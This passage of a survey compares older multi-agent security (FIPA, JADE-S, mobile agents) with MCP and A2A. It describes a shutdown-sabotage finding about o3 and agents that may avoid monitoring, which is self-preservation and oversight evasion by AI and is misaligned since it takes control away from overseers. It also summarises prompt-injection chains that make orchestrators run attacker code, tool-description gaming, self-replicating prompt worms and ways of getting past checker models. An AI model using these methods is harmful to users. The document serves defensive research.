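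Either way, the agent and platform have to exchange security information. The agent specifies whether to encrypt or sign, with whose key and with which algorithm. The platform reports whether an incoming message was encrypted, whether it was signed, and how far it verified the signature. This exchange covers much of what Finin and colleagues wanted agents to be able to reason about, but it takes place between an agent and its platform. The platform can still read any key the agent uses, as any untrusted host can.

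### What JADE implemented

JADE, the Java Agent Development Framework, is a platform that follows FIPA's specifications. Its security add-on, JADE-S, had mixed results. In *Security for a Multi-Agent System based on JADE*, Vila, Schuster and Riera (2007) used it for a learning system at the University of Santiago de Compostela, where teachers and students ran agents on handheld computers.

In JADE-S, every agent belongs to a logged-in user. The AMS signs a certificate naming the agent and its owner, which supplies the authentication that Poslad and Calisti had found missing. An agent can request a signature or encryption with one command. The platform signs or encrypts the whole message body and puts the signature, the algorithm and the public key in the envelope. The receiving platform checks the message before the receiving agent sees it. If the check fails, the platform discards the message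 and returns a failure notice.

Vila and colleagues also considered running SSL between the platform's machines. They rejected it because it encrypts everything the same way, so an agent cannot choose its protection, and because every machine would need the certificates of all the others it dealt with. SSL also does not handle authorization.

JADE-S controlled access only crudely. An administrator could allow or forbid an agent to send messages to the directory facilitator (DF), but any agent with permission could search the directory and add, change or remove entries. Permission to message other agents worked the same way, so a student's agent that could write to a teaching service could ask for anything the service offered. Vila and colleagues considered JADE-S still at an early stage, and changed the architecture of their own system to get finer control.

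### MCP and A2A point by point

MCP and A2A both put security in the transport, as one side of the old dispute had advocated. They rely mostly on TLS, the successor to SSL, which encrypts a connection and lets a client check which server it has reached.

| Point | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Login endpoints must use HTTPS, which is web traffic over TLS. A local server exchanges plain text with the application on the same machine | Production systems must use HTTPS or an equivalent |
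| Signed messages | None in the core protocol | None in the core protocol. An agent can sign its Agent Card |
| Replay and duplicates | Request numbers match answers to requests. A tool can declare that repeating a call does no further harm | Each message has an identifier, which the receiver may use to spot duplicates |
| Directory | Outside the protocol. A separate public registry ties server names to accounts or web domains | An agent can publish its card at a fixed address on its own domain. The protocol sets no standard interface for registries |
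| Who sees the details | Anyone the server chooses to answer | Everyone sees the public card. An agent can keep a fuller card for clients that have logged in |
| Optional | Authorisation | Card signatures, and checking them |

TLS protects one connection at a time. If the conference-planning agent asks the buying agent for a flight, and the buying agent passes the request to a booking agent, each connection is encrypted, but the buying agent can still read the messages it relays and change the dates. The digest that Finin and colleagues designed could be forwarded with the message and let the booking agent detect the change. It would help less with language-model agents because they usually rewrite a request before passing it on, and the planning agent's signature could not cover the buying agent's new wording.

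TLS also stops the simplest replay attack, in which a thief records a connection and sends it again. But airline B may still sell two seats if the buying agent's order times out and its program retries it. A2A allows but does not require the airline to check message identifiers. The July 2026 revision of MCP removed the session that both sides used to share, so the airline's server needs its own way to recognise a repeated order, such as an order number that it issues beforehand and accepts only once.

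Reusing a stolen credential is another form of replay. Anbiaee and colleagues note that A2A sets no strict expiry for tokens, even for sensitive operations. DPoP, an OAuth extension, has the application sign each request with a private key, so a stolen token is useless without that key.

Permissions in A2A and MCP are often as coarse as they were in JADE-S. Anbiaee and colleagues find that A2A tokens typically grant more access than a task needs, and that MCP lacks fine-grained permissions of its own, leaving each server to add them.

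Their analysis covers twelve weaknesses in MCP, A2A and two other agent protocols. They rated the likelihood and impact of each from 1 to 3, multiplied the two, and counted 6 or 9 as high risk. With little public deployment and no incident data to work from, they judged likelihood partly by whether a protocol requires a safeguard, makes it optional or omits it. This can overstate the risk of a protocol if nearly all its users adopt an optional safeguard. But FIPA's experience supports the suspicion that optional safeguards go unused, since its one security field was optional and the main platforms never implemented it.

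### Attacks through directories

In FIPA's design, all the agents on a platform consulted a Directory Facilitator (DF), which became a target for attackers. MCP and A2A have no such central directory, and attackers now target the descriptions that each provider writes about itself.

MCP applications find servers by name and description, without cryptographic evidence, so an attacker can register a server whose name is close to a well-known one. Anbiaee and colleagues point out that nothing enforces naming rules across such a decentralised ecosystem. The official MCP registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, helps by requiring publishers to prove that they control the account or domain in a server's name. But applications do not have to use the registry, and an attacker who owns a lookalike domain can still prove control of it.

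In A2A, as on the web, TLS shows that a card at the fixed address on airline B's domain came from that domain. The buying agent still has to know which domain belongs to airline B, and if it learns this from a third-party list, that list takes over the DF's role. The fuller card for logged-in clients addresses one of Poslad and Calisti's complaints by letting a company show its trading partners services that it hides from strangers.

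The problem they raised with long descriptions is now more serious. An oversized DF entry wasted storage, while a long tool description in MCP takes up context the model needs for its task and often adds to the cost of every call. Anbiaee and colleagues list missing quotas and rate limits among the twelve weaknesses they identify.

Favouritism has changed too, because the DF might have preferred whoever registered first, but a language model chooses by reading tool descriptions. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025), Faghih and colleagues edited only these descriptions. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, each used tools with suitably edited descriptions more than ten times as often as the same tools with their original wording. An airline could win business this way without a false statement or a hidden instruction, and a signature on the description would still verify.

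An initial directory check would not catch two kinds of attack that take effect after an application has chosen a provider. In what Anbiaee and colleagues call runtime workflow shadowing, an attacker already in the communication path waits until the application has selected a genuine tool, then alters the results. In a rug pull, a provider behaves well until others depend on it, then stops doing so.

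### What a sincere message promises

So far the threats have concerned who sent a message and whether it arrived intact. FIPA's language also made a claim about the content. It defined each performative by what the sender believes and what it wants the receiver to believe. The definition of `confirm`, in which agent *i* tells agent *j* that a statement φ is true, has two parts:

- Precondition: B*ᵢ*φ ∧ B*ᵢ*U*ⱼ*φ. Agent *i* believes φ, and believes that *j* is uncertain about it.
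- Intended effect: B*ⱼ*φ. Agent *j* comes to believe φ.

Suppose the buying agent has read that airline B charges for cabin bags, and asks airline C whether this is true. FIPA's definition of `confirm` requires C to believe the claim it confirms. C knows the claim is false but wants the booking, so it sends `confirm` anyway. The buying agent cannot inspect C's beliefs, and every security check passes.

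FIPA acknowledged this gap in a footnote to the definition, which notes that an agent might be insincere, for example to protect confidential information, and places such cases outside the specification's scope. Poslad and Calisti thought that FIPA could not and should not try to prevent agents from lying. They wanted transport-level encryption, integrity checks and signatures to reduce the harm from dishonest agents.

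Others wanted to change the definitions. *Some Legal Aspects of Inter-agent Communication* argues that sincerity should not be part of a performative's standard meaning, though it remains a useful guideline for cooperating agents. Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, report that many later designs define messages by their public consequences instead. Under such a definition, C's `confirm` commits C to the statement, whatever C believes, and anyone can later hold C to it. Signatures work well with this approach because a signed `confirm` is evidence that C made the commitment. The traveller can use it to claim compensation, though probably after paying €400 for the wrong seat.

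MCP and A2A do not define messages in terms of agents' beliefs. A2A does make a task's progress public, with states such as completed, rejected, failed and waiting for input, which partly overlap with FIPA's `refuse` and `inform`. A task marked as completed may still contain a false answer.

In the older systems, a lie about bag charges could affect only what the agent's programmer had allowed, perhaps the total price. With a language model, the message can also change what the agent does next.

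### Injected text that one agent passes to another

A message can do this even if no agent in the conversation is dishonest. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested systems in which one language model, the orchestrator, divides a user's task among specialised agents, such as one that reads web pages and files and another that runs code. The attacker controlled only a page or file that the task led the first agent to read, and made the hostile text in it resemble a technical error report.

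1. The reading agent opens the page and tells the orchestrator what it found, as its job requires.
2. The orchestrator takes the reported error for a real obstacle and plans a way round it.
3. It asks the code-running agent to carry out the plan, and that agent complies because the request comes from the orchestrator.

With GPT-4o, attacks through web pages led the system to run the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of attempts, depending on the orchestrator. For some combinations of model and orchestrator, the attacks succeeded in every attempt. They also worked when the individual agents resisted injections aimed at them and refused to perform harmful actions.

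The reading agent reported what the page said but did not obey it. In FIPA's terms, it sent a sincere `inform`, and the orchestrator then sent a sincere `request`. Both messages would have had valid signatures, and encryption would not have helped, because the hostile text entered before the first message and travelled inside genuine ones. The agent that could run code therefore received the text with the orchestrator's authority.

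*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would install malicious software when a user asked directly, when the instruction was in a retrieved document, and when another agent asked. Of 18 models, 17 complied with at least some direct requests, 15 with the document and all 18 with the other agent. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested 17 models, the counts were 7, 9 and 14. The request from another agent worked on the most models in both versions, but its advantage over a direct request shrank from seven models to one, so the size of the effect seems to depend a good deal on how the test is set up.

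The older defences would help against attacks on the messages themselves. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025), He, Lin and colleagues placed an attacker between the agents to intercept the messages meant for one agent and rewrite them with its own language model. The attack succeeded more than half the time in most of their settings. If the senders had signed their messages and the receiver had checked the signatures, the receiver would have detected the changes.

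These results all come from models from 2024 and 2025. The Google DeepMind tests described earlier found that leading models have since become much better at resisting injected text in tool results, so success rates would probably be lower now. But those tests measured a single agent reading hostile text directly, and the systems that Triedman and colleagues tested were vulnerable even when their agents resisted direct attacks.

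One defence is to have another model read the messages between agents and block any request that does not serve the user's goal. In *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Jha, Triedman and colleagues found attacks that got past such checks even when an advanced model did the checking. The checker sees only part of what is going on, and a step that repairs an apparent error looks as if it serves the goal. They proposed ControlValve, which works out in advance which agents may call which others for a given task, then blocks any other call.

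For the fare errand, the plan might let the orchestrator request fares from the reading agent and a booking from the payment agent, with no route to an agent that runs code. An airline's page could then no longer cause a program to run on the traveller's machine. It could still report a false fare, because the plan allows the call that carries the fare.

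## Why mobile agents did not spread, and what that shows

By 2004 researchers had at least a partial defence against most of the attacks described so far, but hardly anyone ran mobile agents outside a laboratory. That January, at a conference on mobile data management in Berkeley, several people who had worked on the technology tried to explain why. Vigna gave ten reasons in a two-page position paper, based largely on his own experience designing, developing and testing mobile agents. The table sorts them into four groups and numbers them in his order.

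| Group | Reason | Vigna's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 1. They perform poorly | Moving an agent's code and state usually costs more than a remote call |
| Engineering | 2. They are hard to design | Designers cannot easily tell which components will meet, or how they will interact |
| Engineering | 3. They are hard to develop | The code must run in places its programmer cannot foresee, and the tools are often prototypes |
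| Engineering | 4. They are hard to test and debug | An agent may visit machines in no fixed order |
| Security | 5. They are hard to authenticate and control | One agent has several identities |
| Security | 6. Hosts can "brainwash" them | A malicious host can rewrite an agent's code or memory |
| Security | 7. They cannot keep secrets | An agent that signs a contract on a remote host exposes its key there |
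| Security | 10. They resemble worms | A network that carries useful agents can carry malicious ones too |
| Infrastructure | 8. They lack a common infrastructure | Every machine an agent might visit has to install a platform |
| Infrastructure | 9. They lack a shared language | Agents and hosts have no widely accepted vocabulary |

The groups overlap. Vigna's eighth reason is partly that the existing platforms were vulnerable, which he, Fischmeister and Kemmerer had shown in 2001 by attacking three of them.

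Johansen (2004), in *Mobile Agents: Right Concept, Wrong Approach*, blamed the researchers, who had built more than 100 systems, most of which added little to the first few, without agreeing on a standard or solving the hard problems of security and fault tolerance. He expected the idea to return under another name. Gray (2004), in *Mobile agents: overcoming early hype and a bad name*, reported that many software developers saw mobile agents as one step short of viruses. Even those who thought this exaggerated often saw no benefit over their usual methods. His account therefore includes both main explanations, that mobile agents were too dangerous and that they were unnecessary.

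### What spread instead

Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna's *Is Code Still Moving Around?* (2007) compared four ways of dividing work between computers. They had set out the same four designs ten years earlier, when many people expected mobile agents to replace the other three.

| Design | How the traveller gets a fare | Position in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Client-server | The traveller's program sends a question, and the airline's own program answers it | Still the prevailing design |
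| Code on demand | The traveller's computer downloads a program from the airline and runs it | Very successful, mainly as JavaScript in web pages |
| Remote evaluation | The traveller's computer sends a program to the airline's machine, which runs it and returns the result | Used for much the same jobs as in 1997, such as database queries and printing |
| Mobile agent | A running program moves to the airline's machine, then on to the next | Virtually no real-world use |

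Code on demand needed little new engineering. A browser could check where a program came from and run it in a sandbox, and users' computers did work that the server would otherwise have done.

Mobile agents also often used more network traffic than the alternatives. Suppose an agent has *c* kilobytes of code, gathers *r* kilobytes of results at each of *n* airlines, and then goes home. It makes *n* + 1 moves, each time carrying its code and all the results so far, so the total traffic is (*n* + 1)*c* + *rn*(*n* + 1)/2. With remote evaluation, the traveller's computer sends the code to each airline separately and gets each result back directly, for a total of *nc* + *nr*. If *c* = 50, *r* = 20 and *n* = 10, the mobile agent uses 1,650 kilobytes and remote evaluation uses 700. Ordinary requests of one kilobyte each, with 20-kilobyte answers, would use 210. Moving code saves traffic when the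 program can reduce a large amount of data to a small result before sending it.

Carzaniga and colleagues did find a job that suited mobile agents. An agent looking for the busiest connection in a company's network needs to remember only one number, so its state doesn't grow as it travels. It also crosses the management station's connection only twice, when it leaves and when it returns. With the same 50 kilobytes of code and ten stops, that connection carries about 100 kilobytes, against about 500 with remote evaluation, which helps when the network is already having problems. But companies had established technology for this work and a commercial interest in keeping it, and mobile-agent software was in a poor state, so the agents did not spread there either.

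### Whether security was the cause

Carzaniga and colleagues, who knew the field well, wrote that security was "arguably" the primary reason mobile agents failed. They compared a service that returns a document when given its number with one that runs any program a visitor sends to read the documents. The second is harder to secure because its designers have to anticipate everything a program might do, not just bad document numbers. Online shopping, one of the uses researchers most often proposed, also required agents to sign and pay on machines that could read the agents' keys.

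If security was the main obstacle, mobile agents should have spread wherever it mattered little. *Future Directions for Mobile-Agent Research* (Kotz, Gray and Rus, 2002) summarised a discussion among researchers in Zurich in September 2000, which concluded that many applications, perhaps most, did not need the hard security problems solved. For example, a university running calculations on its own idle workstations, or a telephone company managing its own network, would control every host and every agent. Yet in 2007 Carzaniga and colleagues knew of no widespread application of mobile agents, even in network management.

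Code on demand also spread, although it required people to run strangers' programs, sometimes with as little protection as ActiveX controls had. But a website's owner can usually keep secrets and final decisions on its own server, so a user gains little by tampering with the downloaded program. A buying agent that pays at its destination has to carry its secrets and make its decisions on a machine that someone else controls. Security may therefore explain why mobile agents did not take over online shopping, but it explains much less well why they failed inside a single company.

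Other evidence also suggests that developers had more efficient alternatives. Carzaniga and colleagues, like Versteeg, accepted that other methods could do everything mobile agents could. Web search engines then took over one of the most popular proposed uses, finding documents across many sites. According to Kotz and colleagues, developers who wanted mobility for one part of an application had to adopt a large system that tried to do everything, and often had to rewrite the application to fit it. Researchers had published few measurements that might have persuaded them to do so. This lack of measurements also weakens the claim that mobile agents usually performed badly, although the calculation above suggests that they did for many tasks.

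None of this settles the matter, because most of the evidence is the opinion of a small group. Picco took part in the Zurich discussion and co-wrote the 2007 retrospective. He and his co-authors warned that the retrospective was largely a collection of personal views, and they could not tell whether the lack of a secure and reliable system had caused the lack of applications or resulted from it.

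In *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) offer a third explanation, which also covers agent platforms such as FIPA's. They argue that the main bottleneck was the agents themselves, which lacked the general reasoning ability to produce useful applications, so companies had little incentive to adopt complex standards. The 2007 retrospective supports this on one point. Mobile agents were supposed to choose each stop based on what they had learned at the previous one, without consulting the user, but Carzaniga and colleagues found this behaviour difficult to program and could think of few tasks that needed it.

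The need for security probably made mobile agents harder to adopt, but they already offered too little. Language-model agents offer more, and people have adopted them although prompt injection remains unsolved, so users will not necessarily wait for a technology to be safe if it is useful enough. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent, had more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026 by the project's own count. OpenClaw's public marketplace for skills scanned submissions for malware automatically but did not require human review.

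In 2018 NIST withdrew the guide by Jansen and Karygiannis, citing a more complex environment. That reason is a judgement about the guide's age and does not imply that the threats had gone away or that the defences had failed, so the withdrawal is not evidence for any of these explanations over the others.

### The ten reasons applied to language-model agents

Two of Vigna's reasons have largely disappeared. The eighth was the lack of infrastructure, which MCP and A2A now provide. They also require less of an airline than a mobile-agent platform did, because an airline with an MCP server answers requests over the web with its own code and never has to run the traveller's program. Language-model agents have therefore spread mostly through the client-server design that mobile agents were supposed to replace. Petrova and colleagues count more than ten institutional developments between November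 2024 and August 2026, including work by standards bodies, regulators and the payment networks Visa and Mastercard. They think further progress depends more on such institutions than on the design of the protocols.

Vigna's ninth reason, the lack of a shared language, has also weakened because agents can use ordinary language. FIPA's agents had to agree on an ontology in advance, whereas a buying agent can ask an airline what "flexible fare" means and use the answer. Bădică and colleagues point out that this flexibility makes agents less predictable, since the purpose of a message is no longer explicit and the same prompt can produce different responses. Natural language also gives attackers more places to hide instructions, which makes brainwashing, Vigna's sixth reason, much easier, as airline C's reply showed.

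The other reasons fare as follows.

- Performance (1) has changed. An agent that stays in place does not pay to move its code and state, but it pays to run a model. Bădică and colleagues consider it an open question whether natural-language messages are efficient enough for thousands of agents talking to each other. The cost has clearly not prevented adoption.
- Design (2) is still difficult. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, started with 22,848 closed issue reports from 21 projects and narrowed them to 944 that concerned the multi-agent systems themselves. Their recommendations are about coordinating agents, connecting tools and handling memory. The study does not compare these projects with other software, so it cannot show that they are harder to build.
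- Development (3) has become easier. A model can often use a tool it has never encountered by reading its description, which a mobile agent's programmer would have had to anticipate.
- Testing (4) has become harder. A mobile agent's route could vary, but its program gave the same result from the same state and inputs, and Vigna's own tracing method relied on this. A language model may give different answers to the same prompt. Mallah adds that some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, so he considers evaluations that do not control for this invalid.
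- Authentication (5) is no simpler, since a language-model agent has at least five identities where Vigna counted four.
- Secrets (7) are easier to protect when the model does not need to read them. Vigna's objection applied to an agent that could not contact its home, and a language-model agent usually can, so a separate program can hold the card number.

### Worms and self-replicating prompts

Vigna's tenth reason was that mobile agents resemble worms. Roth (2004), in *Obstacles to the Adoption of Mobile Agents*, went further and called malware the only widespread form of mobile agent. He traced the idea to the worm programs that Shoch and Hupp described at Xerox's research centre PARC in 1982, which were inspired by John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975).

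Roth's remark also bears on why useful mobile agents failed. A worm doesn't need an administrator to install a platform or agree to a standard, because it exploits whatever weakness it finds. Its author usually doesn't mind if some hosts destroy it, and the victims pay for the computing and network traffic. Most of the problems that put companies off mobile agents therefore don't affect a worm's author.

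Text can spread between language-model agents. An agent can read a hostile message, save part of it in memory, read it back in a later session and repeat it to other agents, which may do the same. The Christmas greeting that Chess described in 1998 spread similarly, but it needed people to run it, while a self-replicating prompt only needs an agent to follow it.

Zhang and colleagues tested such an attack on unmodified OpenClaw software in isolated networks. It succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, and in separate tests it spread through as many as five agents in turn. It weakened as it spread because models reword the text they pass on, changing or dropping parts of it. Infection rates were similar in a smaller experiment on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program.

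The same study found that OpenClaw's existing sandbox stopped the attack completely, but in the public configurations it examined, almost nobody had switched on the controls that would have broken the cycle. FIPA's optional security field was also rarely used. The experiments show that text can spread this way between common agents, but not how far it would spread in ordinary use, where agents run different models and people sometimes notice odd messages.

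Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, explain why ordinary permissions may not help. Traditional access control treats writing to a file as the main threat to its integrity and reading as a threat to confidentiality. But a language model that reads hostile text may change what it does next, so reading can be the more dangerous operation. They describe the pattern as three events in order:

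*W*(*f*, *t*₁) ≺ *R*(*f*, *t*₂) ≺ *A*(*t*₃)

Here *W* writes attacker-influenced text to a file *f*, *R* later brings that file into the model's context, *A* is a high-risk action, and ≺ means "happens before". The buying agent may have permission for all three. It may save a note from airline C in one session, read its notes in the next and then make a payment. A rule that checks each step separately would not flag this sequence.

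In their proposed defence, the platform marks text that outsiders have influenced and stops the agent from reading it back into the model's context. The platform also protects configuration files from change, keeps free-form summaries out of trusted memory and reduces what the agent may do after it has read outside text. Zha and Wang prove that, under these rules, hostile text cannot complete the sequence through stored files. The guarantee depends on the marks staying accurate, including when a model rewrites the text. Like the rule once planned for Aglets, the defence limits an agent according to what it has read.

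### Repeating old work or facing new threats

Botti (2025) argues in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* that these new terms describe what his field already calls intelligent agents and multi-agent systems. He writes that by 2010 researchers had studied and partly solved the problems of getting agents to communicate, cooperate and govern themselves. They had standard message languages, auctions for assigning tasks, methods of negotiation and argument, and measures of trust and reputation that help an agent decide whom to deal with. Builders who ignore this work are likely to repeat its mistakes. The history of directories supports his argument. Poslad and Calisti warned in 2000 about sellers who wrote their own unchecked descriptions, and MCP applications now choose tools by reading such descriptions.

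His case is weaker for security than for coordination. Poslad and Calisti identified real faults, but FIPA's security specification had no reported users, so it doesn't give today's builders a tested design to adopt. Protecting an agent from its host was also largely unsolved. In 2002 Kotz and colleagues complained of the same habit among mobile-agent researchers, who they said tended to reinvent ideas from distributed computing, rename them and publish them again.

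Mallah, writing to NIST for the Future of Life Institute, argues that threats to AI agents differ in kind from those to traditional software, and gives five categories.

| Category | What Mallah means | How new it is |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | Text can change an agent's behaviour without changing its code | New in how it works, though programs had misused a user's rights before |
| Wider scope of action | One compromised agent can send email, move money and reach other systems | Mostly a matter of degree |
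| Insecure credentials | Agents hold broad permissions that do not expire | Old, and Mallah himself calls it a basic design failure |
| Insider threat | An agent pursues its own aims through permitted actions and may learn to avoid monitoring | The newest, since the older research looked for a hostile author or a programming error |
| Emergent behaviour | Groups of agents do things that nobody designed any of them to do | Partly old, since Carzaniga and colleagues warned in 2007 that groups of mobile agents might be hard to predict |

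As evidence for the insider threat, Mallah cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. The tests don't show that a model could hide from an organisation's monitoring for months, which is the more serious part of his claim.

His best argument is that a security assessment can establish less about a language-model agent than about a conventional program. Existing frameworks assume that a system has a limited number of entry points and gives predictable outputs for given inputs. Reviewers can often rely on earlier test results for a conventional program, but a language-model agent may receive a sentence that no reviewer tried. Testing every agent separately would also miss problems that arise only when agents interact.

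The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Mallah accepts that granting only necessary permissions, checking every request and layering defences all carry over from conventional security, and complains that builders do too little of this. Bădică and colleagues share Botti's irritation at the new terminology, but describe language-based communication as "a new kind of wheel" whose failures researchers are still exploring.

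Botti classifies problems by the job that agents have to do, such as communicating or deciding whom to trust, and so considers most of today's problems old. Some of them are new under Mallah's classification, which is based on how the attack works and what a defender can guarantee. Their underlying disagreement is about how far to trust a defence whose designers assumed that programs behave predictably.

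The worm experiments support each of them on a different point. OpenClaw's sandbox, an old kind of defence, stopped the attack without having to predict what the model would do. In Zha and Wang's tests, ordinary permissions failed because the attack used only actions the agents were allowed to take.
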